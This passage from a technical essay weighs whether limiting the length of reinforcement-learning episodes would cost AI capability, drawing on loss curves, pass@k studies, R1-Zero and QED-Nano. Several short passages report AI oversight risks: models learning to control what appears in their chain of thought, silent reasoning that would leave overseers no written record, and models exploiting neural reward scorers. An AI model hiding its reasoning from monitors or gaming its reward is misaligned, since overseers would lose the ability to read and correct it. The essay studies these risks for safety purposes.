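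That is a reasonable guess, but other things also changed at both companies, and timing is weaker evidence than a comparison of models with the same loss. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not concentrated on this kind of setup. If so, some of the gains elsewhere were specific to the kind of work developers trained for, and a general index makes them look broader than they are.

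Recent evidence, some of it from Anthropic, also supports Pachocki's view. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's figures, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. This is what one would expect if pretraining still matters, but Anthropic presumably improved the later training as well, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) documents that models with lower loss also tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning.

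### A regression on open models

In November 2026, while working at Aether, Vladimir Ivanov estimated the two contributions statistically from a larger set of models. He included every reasoning model with public weights (the trained parameters), an available base model and a score on Epoch AI's index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. The resulting 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters.

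Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text newer than the training data of any of the models. He used three mixtures (web pages, code and miscellaneous text), each made from three datasets, and adjusted the results for the different ways in which models divide text into tokens. Then he fitted an equation of this form:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient b gives the effect of base model quality, and c gives the yearly improvement among models whose bases predict text equally well. He found that c was 6.9 index points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

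Over the same period, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Improvement at a fixed loss was 6.9 points a year, or 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The kind of text made little difference. Stricter checks, such as using models from only one company, changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the error range each time.

The 52% can't be attributed to RL alone, because the release date in the regression stands in for everything that improved with time apart from base loss. This includes RL, supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and longer reasoning at the time of use. It could also include some pretraining improvements that make a model better at useful things without improving its average prediction. The two rates also describe somewhat different groups, since the 6.9 comes from all 19 models, including small ones, and the 13.3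 comes from the models that were the best of their time.

The regression also misses the jump from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model, which was worth 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, because all 19 models in the sample were already reasoning models. It measures only how fast later training and related methods improved after that jump. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed frontier models. He is especially doubtful that it would apply if developers agreed to cap loss and could improve their models only by other means. Kaplan expects such a cap to push developers towards RL, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports.

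### Doubts about OpenAI's loss figures

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have emphasised code more in recent training. A newer model could therefore predict OpenAI's code much better without improving as much at anything else. That would exaggerate both the 2026 acceleration and the importance of pretraining.

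In Ivanov's data, the open models' losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, so a model that was better at predicting code was usually better at predicting the rest. The correlation was weaker for some individual datasets. Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models, though, and OpenAI could have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the open developers did. Only OpenAI can settle this, by publishing losses on ordinary prose as well.

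thezvi doubts that Ord is right but raises another problem. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model has a loss of 0.90 on it, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer needs only 900 tokens, an equally good model has the same total spread over fewer tokens, so its loss rises to 1.00. A shift of that size would be larger than most of the differences in OpenAI's chart. It could have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would weaken the claim that pretraining stood still after 2023. But the curve is also nearly flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, after the switch, and Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 doesn't reach back to GPT-4.

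Loss may also stop being a reliable measure of capability once somebody has a reason to manipulate it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable the model was otherwise.

### Short and long episodes in these data

None of these figures separates RL on short episodes from RL on long ones. Kaplan's comparisons combine everything after pretraining, and a developer that restricted episode length would give up only part of it. The release dates hint at which part, since every model in his same-loss comparisons came out by April 2025, early in the shift to long tool-using tasks. OpenAI trained o1 on single problems with checkable answers, and o1 accounts for 15.5 of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. So a large gain at fixed loss came from training in which the model wrote a long chain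 of thought but acted only once, by answering. A developer that allowed long enough chains of thought could have kept that gain under a ban on agentic episodes.

Most long-task training came later, so this doesn't show that long episodes add little. Ivanov's sample does cover that later period, but his equation has no variable for episode length, and developers publish too little about their episodes for anyone to add one. If, for illustration, half of the 6.9 points a year depended on long episodes, a developer that avoided them would lose about 3.5 points a year, or roughly a quarter of the open frontier's progress. It would lose about 5% of that progress if the share were a tenth, and about half if all 6.9 points depended on long episodes.

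Even a precise estimate of that kind would describe an average over many benchmarks. A model could lose only a few points on the index and still be much worse at week-long projects, if those make up a small part of the tests.

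## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out ones already there?

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but by Kaplan's figures o1 scores 15.5 points higher on a version of Epoch AI's capability index. Reinforcement learning (RL) may have given o1 abilities that GPT-4o lacks, or it may have made o1 use abilities that both models have. Researchers call the second possibility elicitation. If RL only elicits abilities, a developer that wants to avoid long episodes might bring out the same ones with better sampling or RL on brief tasks. If long-task RL builds new abilities, the developer needs another way to build them.

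### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual test gives each model many attempts at the same problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts,

pass@k = 1 − 0.98ᵏ

which is 2% at k = 1, about 18% at k = 10 and about 87% at k = 100.

Suppose a model solves each of ten test problems 2% of the time before RL. After RL, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Pass@1 has risen from 2% to 48%, but pass@100 has fallen from 87% to 80%. RL has made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can ever solve.

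Whether an ability was "already there" before RL depends partly on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, while one with a 0.01% rate has a 2.5% chance. If RL raised that 0.01% to 50%, the ability would probably count as new in a test that allowed 256 attempts and as already there in one that allowed 100,000.

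### The evidence that RL mostly elicits

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, code and image-based problems. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct, the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem.

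They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came later.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the 25 hardest problems that one original model had solved in a set of school mathematics. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also tested a model distilled from a stronger one. It beat its original at every k, which shows that the test can detect an expanded range.

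Other papers also found that models without RL can narrow or close the gap when given more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after RL, and the same model before RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL made models much better at recalling facts, but their lead over the versions without RL shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

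### Longer training and fairer tests

All of this could reflect RL runs that were too short. In the ProRL project, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied problems, and argued that this took it past the limits of its starting model. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) retested that model and several others.

The retest needed a higher token limit because an unfinished attempt counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ProRL's starting model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its attempts, and ProRL's own model in 2.0%. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, ProRL's model scored about 72% at k = 1, against 60% for its starting model, but was 2.1 points behind at k = 128. The underlying counts imply that longer training enabled the model to solve 11 problems its starting model had missed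 in all 128 attempts, but that it no longer solved 33 that its starting model had solved.

Larger models did better. AceReason, an RL-trained model with 7 billion parameters, gained 22 problems and lost 14, and stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 128. Chen Yang also retested four of the models from Yue and colleagues on a different set of problems. The curves crossed for all four, but none of the crossings was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Such tests often miss small differences, so the retest weakens the original finding but doesn't overturn it.

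The losses seem to come from a small group of problems. ProRL's starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, it usually settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. It got better at most other hard problems. The losses look like a flaw in the training method that better methods might fix, and are weak evidence for any fixed limit on what RL can do.

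Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined where the gain at k = 1 comes from. Yang compared 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Each gain had three possible sources: finishing within the token limit more often, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third source did not add more than 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, five still fit that description after further attempts and a reading of the solutions.

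Under a tight token limit, most of the gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. On problems where RL models did better with 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. A developer could get that part of the gain by allowing longer answers.

There are exceptions. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RL to train a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. Within 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of 300 problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned version from which RL had started. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version had not, and failed one that the earlier version had solved. RL may have had more to add here because models see a great deal of school and competition mathematics before RL begins, but probably much less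 formal specification. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also suggests that the starting point matters. RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, while RL after supervised fine-tuning mostly made the model more consistent.

These comparisons only cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3. I think most of the gain on short mathematics problems at that scale comes from bringing out abilities the models already had. Whether the same is true of frontier models is still an open question.

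### Sampling from the original model instead

If the abilities are already there, a developer might be able to bring them out without RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by changing only how a model selects its words. Their method, power sampling, favours likely answers by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

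Power sampling differs from the common practice of lowering the "temperature", which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single continuation with a total probability of 0.40, and another leads to two continuations with 0.25 each. Lowering the temperature favors the second opening, whose total is 0.50. Squaring the probability of each complete answer gives 0.16 for the first opening and 0.125 for the second, so power sampling favors the first. To approximate this, the program writes a block of text, then goes back to a random point, rewrites from there, and tends to keep the version with the higher probability under the model. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block.

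The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem, were:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Without training or a checker, power sampling recovered most of RL's gain in mathematics and outperformed RL in code. Low-temperature sampling alone achieved about two-thirds of RL's gain in mathematics. But this comparison used a modest RL run on one set of mathematics problems, so matching it falls far short of matching o1.

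The method also scales badly with length. It generates about NT/4B times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the length of a block. The ratio was 8.84 for answers averaging 679 tokens. At the same settings, a 60,000-token attempt at the online shop's double-charge problem would require generating about 780 times as many tokens, or 47 million. Every rewrite would also invalidate the tool results that came after it, so the program would have to restore the sandbox and run those commands again. It couldn't undo an email or a payment sent outside a sandbox.

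### Combining skills the model already has

Long projects consist largely of familiar operations in new combinations. A model that can search code, write a test and edit a file may still be unable to combine these skills. If RL teaches it to do so, calling the result "elicitation" would overlook the ability the model has gained.

Experiments have given conflicting results about when this happens. Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that RL can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) got a less encouraging result with chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large improvements when fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but none when it had included only the separate skills.

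Practice on separate skills doesn't seem to be enough either. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after RL, yet mostly failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills might not prepare a model for combined tasks.

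Once a model has practised some combinations, it can extend them to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on the unlinked problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. The kind of combination also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. The model learned to combine two subtasks of similar size before it learned long, lopsided sequences, and some of those stayed unreliable. A long software project, in which each step depends on the one before, is probably more like the lopsided sequences.

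### Tasks that use tools

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that RL does add abilities when a task needs several steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, with up to five rounds of searching, and tested it on 100 new two-step questions like this one. Within 64 attempts, the RL version solved 81 and the original solved 77. The gap widened with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

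That is weak evidence for such a general claim. RL gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The RL version was also slightly worse at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%), so the training didn't bring even the usual gain in reliability. Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that RL mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used.

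*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a study of longer software tasks, is more informative about what RL changes. The starting model failed 83 runs on the DeepSWE benchmark, but the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the required change. RL then turned some of these failures into successes and cut the median run from 150 steps to 98. The starting model evidently had most of the necessary skills, but pass@k can miss this because it counts only runs that pass every test. A model that always leaves out the same last check will fail however many attempts it gets.

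RL may supply some of those missing habits. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared agents before and after RL and found that the trained agents checked their own work and recovered from failed commands more often, though recovery was still their weakest ability.

### Why elicitation gets harder as tasks get longer

A high pass@k helps in practice only if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. When code has thorough tests, a program can do this, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may still be useful. But if the task is to build a complete payment system, somebody would have to review 1,000 of them. If each took an agent a day to build, the attempts would take almost three years of agent time.

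RL also needs successes to learn from, and these become rarer as tasks get longer. *E3-TIR* (2026) gives the simple example of an agent that gets each step right half the time. Such an agent completes ten steps without a mistake in about one attempt in 1,000, and twenty steps in about one in a million.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes RL needs, using very small models in a puzzle world. When the right action was rare, a training run either learned it everywhere or not at all. A run had about an even chance of learning it when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success was 35. If that number carried over to the agent above, which is a big assumption, the agent would need about 36,000 attempts for an even chance of learning the ten-step task and 37 million for the twenty-step task.

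An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes twenty steps in about 12% of attempts, which gives RL enough successes to learn from. Agents can also notice and correct mistakes, so their success rate doesn't have to fall this fast as tasks get longer. Training on shorter tasks could therefore make long ones learnable, but the last stage would still be RL on long tasks. A developer that ruled out that stage would need training on shorter tasks alone to make the model reliable enough.

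Better pretraining data can also make successes more common. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an early version of an 80-billion-parameter base model that was trained on hard reasoning problems without tool use. This version did much worse than a comparable Qwen model on most agent tasks. Adding records of tool use to pretraining closed much of the gap, and later RL was more stable and reached higher performance. A cap on episode length would permit this kind of pretraining. However, some of the records came from the developer's own RL runs, so a developer that avoided long-horizon RL would have to get its long records elsewhere.

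## Do hard short problems require training on long chains of reasoning?

A developer that capped episode length might lose some ability on short problems as well as the ability it would expect to lose on long projects. An olympiad problem takes a few lines to state, and a grader can check the solution in minutes, but the models that do best on such problems have learned through RL to write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. The entanglement claim is that they need that training, so a cap on episodes would also make a model worse at short tasks.

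The entanglement claim is that training on long chains of thought gets a model further than training on short chains and writing longer ones in use, or than starting from a base so good that the model needs little written reasoning. This is stronger than the familiar observation that models do better when they reason at length. The claim also concerns only reasoning. A ban on "long-horizon RL" could cover both long chains of thought and long tasks with tools, but evidence that a model must practise reasoning for 50,000 tokens doesn't show that it must practise operating a terminal for a day.

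### How R1-Zero learned to write more

The best-documented case for the claim is R1-Zero, the experimental version of DeepSeek's R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company took its V3 base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and ran RL on problems in mathematics, code and logic. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The model earned nothing extra for length, yet its answers grew steadily longer. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly.

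DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

Length and accuracy rose together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. A model that learns to check its work will write more and also be right more often. The closest thing to an experiment came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on each answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped, so the old limit had been holding the model back. An attempt that hits the limit gets no reward for its answer, though, so some of the jump may only reflect attempts that were already on the way to a correct answer and now had room to finish. A second training run that kept the limit at a few thousand tokens throughout would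 show how much of the 62-point gain depended on length.

The same figures suggest that a cap on chains of thought would have to be tighter than about 30,000 tokens to do serious damage. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts in each, and 79% of those steps came before the limit went up. A developer with a cap of about 30,000 tokens could have run most of this training almost unchanged, though it would have missed the late jump.

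OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its own reasoning models. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay from the time of o3's announcement, reports OpenAI's view that most of the improvement in these models came from longer chains of thought and from using RL to make them better. The gap in capability between GPT-4o and o1 fits this account. The essay also gives an extreme example of heavy computation on a short task. ARC-AGI is a set of small visual puzzles on which the average paid crowd worker scores 75%. At its most expensive setting, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, o3 scored 88%. However, that was the cost of using the model, and a model can reason for longer in use than it did in training.

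### The proofs of 2026

AI systems have since moved from contest problems to open research questions, some of which can also be stated very briefly. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that long-standing problems in theoretical computer science are now being solved too fast for him to blog about each one. He made an exception for the conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009.

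The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The degree, d, is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. The influence of a variable is roughly how much the value changes when that variable flips. The conjecture says that if the value varies by more than a trivial amount across inputs, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), however many variables there are. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs.

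The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture using its own research system, which ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The complete proof came on the third day, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). The system then improved the proof twice, and each version passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) takes about 27 pages to set out the argument for other specialists, even with a weaker numerical bound to keep it readable.

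The problem can be stated in a sentence and a program can check the proof, yet the search took three days. This is weaker evidence for entanglement than it seems, because three days is the running time of a whole system. Several instances of the model studied existing results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate reasoning, so no single chain of thought need have lasted nearly that long. PSI and Blanc and colleagues identify the model only as a non-public one from Anthropic, which doesn't disclose how long its training episodes are, so the model may have trained on week-long research tasks or on nothing longer than an hour.

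OpenAI has said slightly more about the internal model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, including that it trained the model for long-running tasks. That training is plausibly part of why the model succeeded. A better base model is another plausible reason, and Pachocki links OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs to better base models. The proofs are good evidence that long runs help with problems that are short to state, but weak evidence about what kind of training made those runs productive.

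### Answering without writing anything down

A language model also does some reasoning within the computation that produces each token, without writing it out. If this silent reasoning became good enough, a model could solve hard short problems even if its developer forbade long chains of thought.

Models are getting better at reasoning without a chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes improve this ability. They also studied RL, but the effect they highlight there is that a model can become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. These findings mildly support the idea that the ability to reason without a chain of thought comes mostly from the base model.

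In December 2026, LessWrong writer draganover combined OpenAI's results with other evidence and estimated that OpenAI's internal model can, without any visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, models will manage hour-long tasks this way in 2027. The main figures come second-hand from *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) on Barlark, a satirical news site written by an AI, so they deserve some caution. A separate check covered 25 open models.

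Twenty-five minutes is about twice the time AIME allows per problem, but well below the International Mathematical Olympiad's average of 90 minutes per problem and less than a quarter of the 110-minute time horizon METR measured for o3 in spring 2025. Even the top of the error bar is less than half of o3's figure. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it suggests that one of the best base models, without written reasoning, is still behind a reasoning model from about a year and a half earlier. The gap could close quickly if pretraining loss keeps falling at its 2026 pace.

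These estimates are also hard to apply to a restricted developer because they come from finished models. Most of the recent ones have presumably had a great deal of RL on long chains of thought before being tested on answering immediately. The public interface for Claude models doesn't always allow such a test. By Barlark's account, the analysis excluded any Claude model that still reasoned on more than 10% of samples, and for the others it marked the samples with reasoning wrong. Practice at written reasoning may improve silent reasoning, just as someone who has worked through hundreds of integrals on paper starts to see some answers immediately. A fair test would use a model that had never trained on long chains, but no such result is public for a frontier base model.

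A change of architecture can also let a model do more computation without producing more tokens. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. On one benchmark of silent reasoning, it scores about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend line for earlier models, and on another, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 8 above. A limit on tokens wouldn't restrict this extra computation, but nobody can read it. If a developer adopted short episodes to make its models easier to oversee, then used silent reasoning to recover the lost capability, it would give up the written record that overseers currently rely on.

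### QED-Nano

The other evidence against entanglement comes from *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without tools.

They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model that already reasoned at length. First they fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model with 685 billion parameters. Then they ran RL with GRPO, making 16 attempts at each problem. A second model marked each proof out of 7, using a marking scheme for that problem that gave partial credit for specific intermediate results. They removed problems that the starting model never solved or solved in at least 70% of attempts.

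Qu and colleagues limited each response in this RL training to 50,000 tokens. They decided against allowing longer responses and raising the training limit to match, because the updates would become too noisy. Instead, they used a method called Reasoning Cache, in which the model writes a segment, receives a summary of its progress, and continues from there.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
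|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| QED-Nano | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| QED-Nano with scaffold | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

With the scaffold, a model less than a hundredth the size of its teacher performed roughly as well as the teacher. In the scaffold, the model writes a set of solutions, writes new ones based on random selections from the old ones, and picks a winner in a knockout tournament. This took about 2 million tokens per problem, about 40 times the limit on a response in training. Even without a scaffold, the model's answers on IMO-ProofBench averaged about 94,000 tokens, nearly twice the training limit. So for contest proofs, a model doesn't have to train on episodes as long as the work it will later do.

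The results also count against the idea that length itself improves accuracy. When Qu and colleagues ran RL on the original model, its answers became longer. The example proofs used for fine-tuning were at most 45,000 tokens long, but the fine-tuned model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, repeating itself until it reached the length limit, especially on problems it got wrong. RL on the fine-tuned model shortened its answers and still raised its scores.

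QED-Nano is a much weaker example of doing without long reasoning, because 50,000 tokens is short only by current standards. It is about a hundred times the length of a typical episode in 2022 and 2023, and more than R1-Zero's limit for most of its training. QED-Nano also got long chains of thought from its starting model and its teacher. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on the same set of thousands of proofs from a strong model, then graded the proofs each version wrote from 0 to 7. The reasoning version averaged 2.85, but the plain base model never got above 0.29 at any of eight learning rates.

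A third version, trained to follow instructions and answer without a long chain of thought, reached 2.11, about three-quarters of the reasoning version's score. Some kind of earlier training was clearly essential, but long reasoning may account for only part of the benefit. Qwen's developers could have trained the instruction-following version on outputs from reasoning models, which would weaken the case that long reasoning accounts for only part.

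Olympiad proofs are also weak evidence about research ability. Qu and colleagues observe that QED-Nano tends to calculate by brute force rather than find an elegant idea early, and they treat discovering new ideas as an unsolved problem. A proof like that of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture may require an ability that this training doesn't provide.

### Whether practice with tools carries over

R1-Zero and QED-Nano learned from episodes in which the model only wrote text, so a developer could train both in the same way without any tool-using episodes. Excluding those episodes would still reduce models' ability on short problems if practice on long agentic tasks also made them better at mathematics or self-contained code.

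Training on long agentic tasks might help models solve hard short problems. An agent that spends hours debugging gets a lot of practice at noticing mistakes, and *OpenForgeRL* found that RL made agents check their own work more often. That habit should help with proofs. But an agent can run code to see whether it works, so it may get less practice at working out the answer in advance, which contest problems require. Agentic training also uses compute that could otherwise go to mathematics.

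A developer could test this directly by further training two copies of a reasoning model with the same computing power, one on single problems and the other on long tool-using tasks, then giving both the same olympiad problems without tools. Testing both copies on long software tasks would also show whether training on single problems helps with long tasks. Published results mostly concern transfer between subjects or between similar kinds of task.

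Those results suggest that transfer occurs but is patchy. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites one study in which RL on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning did, and another in which the benefit was uneven and less common tasks needed their own training data. R1-Zero succeeded in mathematics but remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions.

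Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. QED-Nano's starting model was good at final answers but poor at proofs. An experienced evaluator on the project found circular arguments and unjustified simplifications in its proofs, and blamed training that had focused too heavily on final answers. But when Qu and colleagues ran RL on proofs alone, scores on final-answer questions rose by 10 points. If transfer between two kinds of olympiad problem can be this uneven, the fact that finished models are good at both agentic tasks and short problems doesn't show that agentic training helps with the short ones.

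Some indirect evidence, however, suggests that tool-heavy RL has not greatly improved short, self-contained coding. WeirdML V2, which tests short coding problems without outside tools, was the only Epoch AI measure that showed no acceleration. A large improvement should have appeared on benchmarks like this one. But this is a single benchmark, and Epoch AI compared time periods rather than kinds of training.

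### What each restriction would cost

A rule that allowed only single answers, with no working, would reduce capability the most. It would have ruled out R1-Zero's training, and developers would have to rely on silent reasoning. That may already be enough for frontier models to solve many AIME problems, if they keep the ability without the long-chain training they have had so far, but it probably isn't enough for olympiad problems.

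How much a limit on chain-of-thought length hurts performance depends on the limit. Ross Taylor's 2023 model, limited to about 4,000 tokens, showed none of R1-Zero's gains from length, though its base model was also weaker. DeepSeek ran most of R1-Zero's training with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. QED-Nano, with a limit of 50,000, came close to much larger models on olympiad proofs, with help from a teacher that had no such limit. For contest mathematics, a limit in the tens of thousands of tokens therefore seems high enough, while one in the low thousands seems too low. Nobody outside the leading companies can say where the threshold lies for open research problems, or whether there is one.

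Banning training on long tool-using episodes has not been shown to hurt a model's performance on problems it can solve by reasoning alone, as long as the ban doesn't also limit chains of thought. A limit measured in tokens would restrict both. A developer worried mainly about agents acting in the world could instead limit tool calls without limiting the length of the model's reasoning.

Whether a limit on the credit horizon allows R1-Zero's training similarly depends on what counts as a step. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, and GRPO applied it to the whole chain of thought. If a rule counts the entire response, including the reasoning, as one step, this training satisfies even the strictest limit on credit between steps. If each paragraph of reasoning is a step and can be credited only with its own score, the rule excludes this method, and the developer needs a way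 to score each paragraph. DeepSeek avoided using neural models to score R1-Zero's reasoning or results because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale RL.

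## Can training on short episodes produce models that finish long tasks?

A developer could cap training episodes at twenty tool calls and still deploy the model on tasks that take days and require hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers have tested this kind of transfer from short to long tasks mostly on small models. One model kept improving at 32 times its training length, while another usually failed when the task length doubled.

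### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the run. Then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, and the chance of success falls to s after

n = ln s / ln p

steps.

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

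Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

If the success rate on a task were just the per-step success rate raised to the number of steps, a developer restricted to short episodes would have little to worry about, because short episodes can raise the per-step rate. One practical difficulty is that short episodes provide less training signal as the model gets more reliable. At 99.9% per step, a twenty-step attempt succeeds 98% of the time, so in about 85% of groups of eight attempts, all eight succeed and GRPO gets no signal. Half of 693-step attempts, by contrast, would fail. But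 the developer could run larger groups of short attempts. Eight 693-step attempts use as many steps as 277 twenty-step attempts, of which five or six would fail, and each failure would narrow the mistake down to twenty steps.

The bigger problem is that the formula's assumptions are often false. It predicts that a model's horizon at 80% success is about a third of its horizon at 50%, whatever the value of p. METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Later steps may be less reliable, but the discrepancy could also arise because METR's tasks vary in difficulty at a given length. Other experiments have tested directly whether later steps are less reliable.

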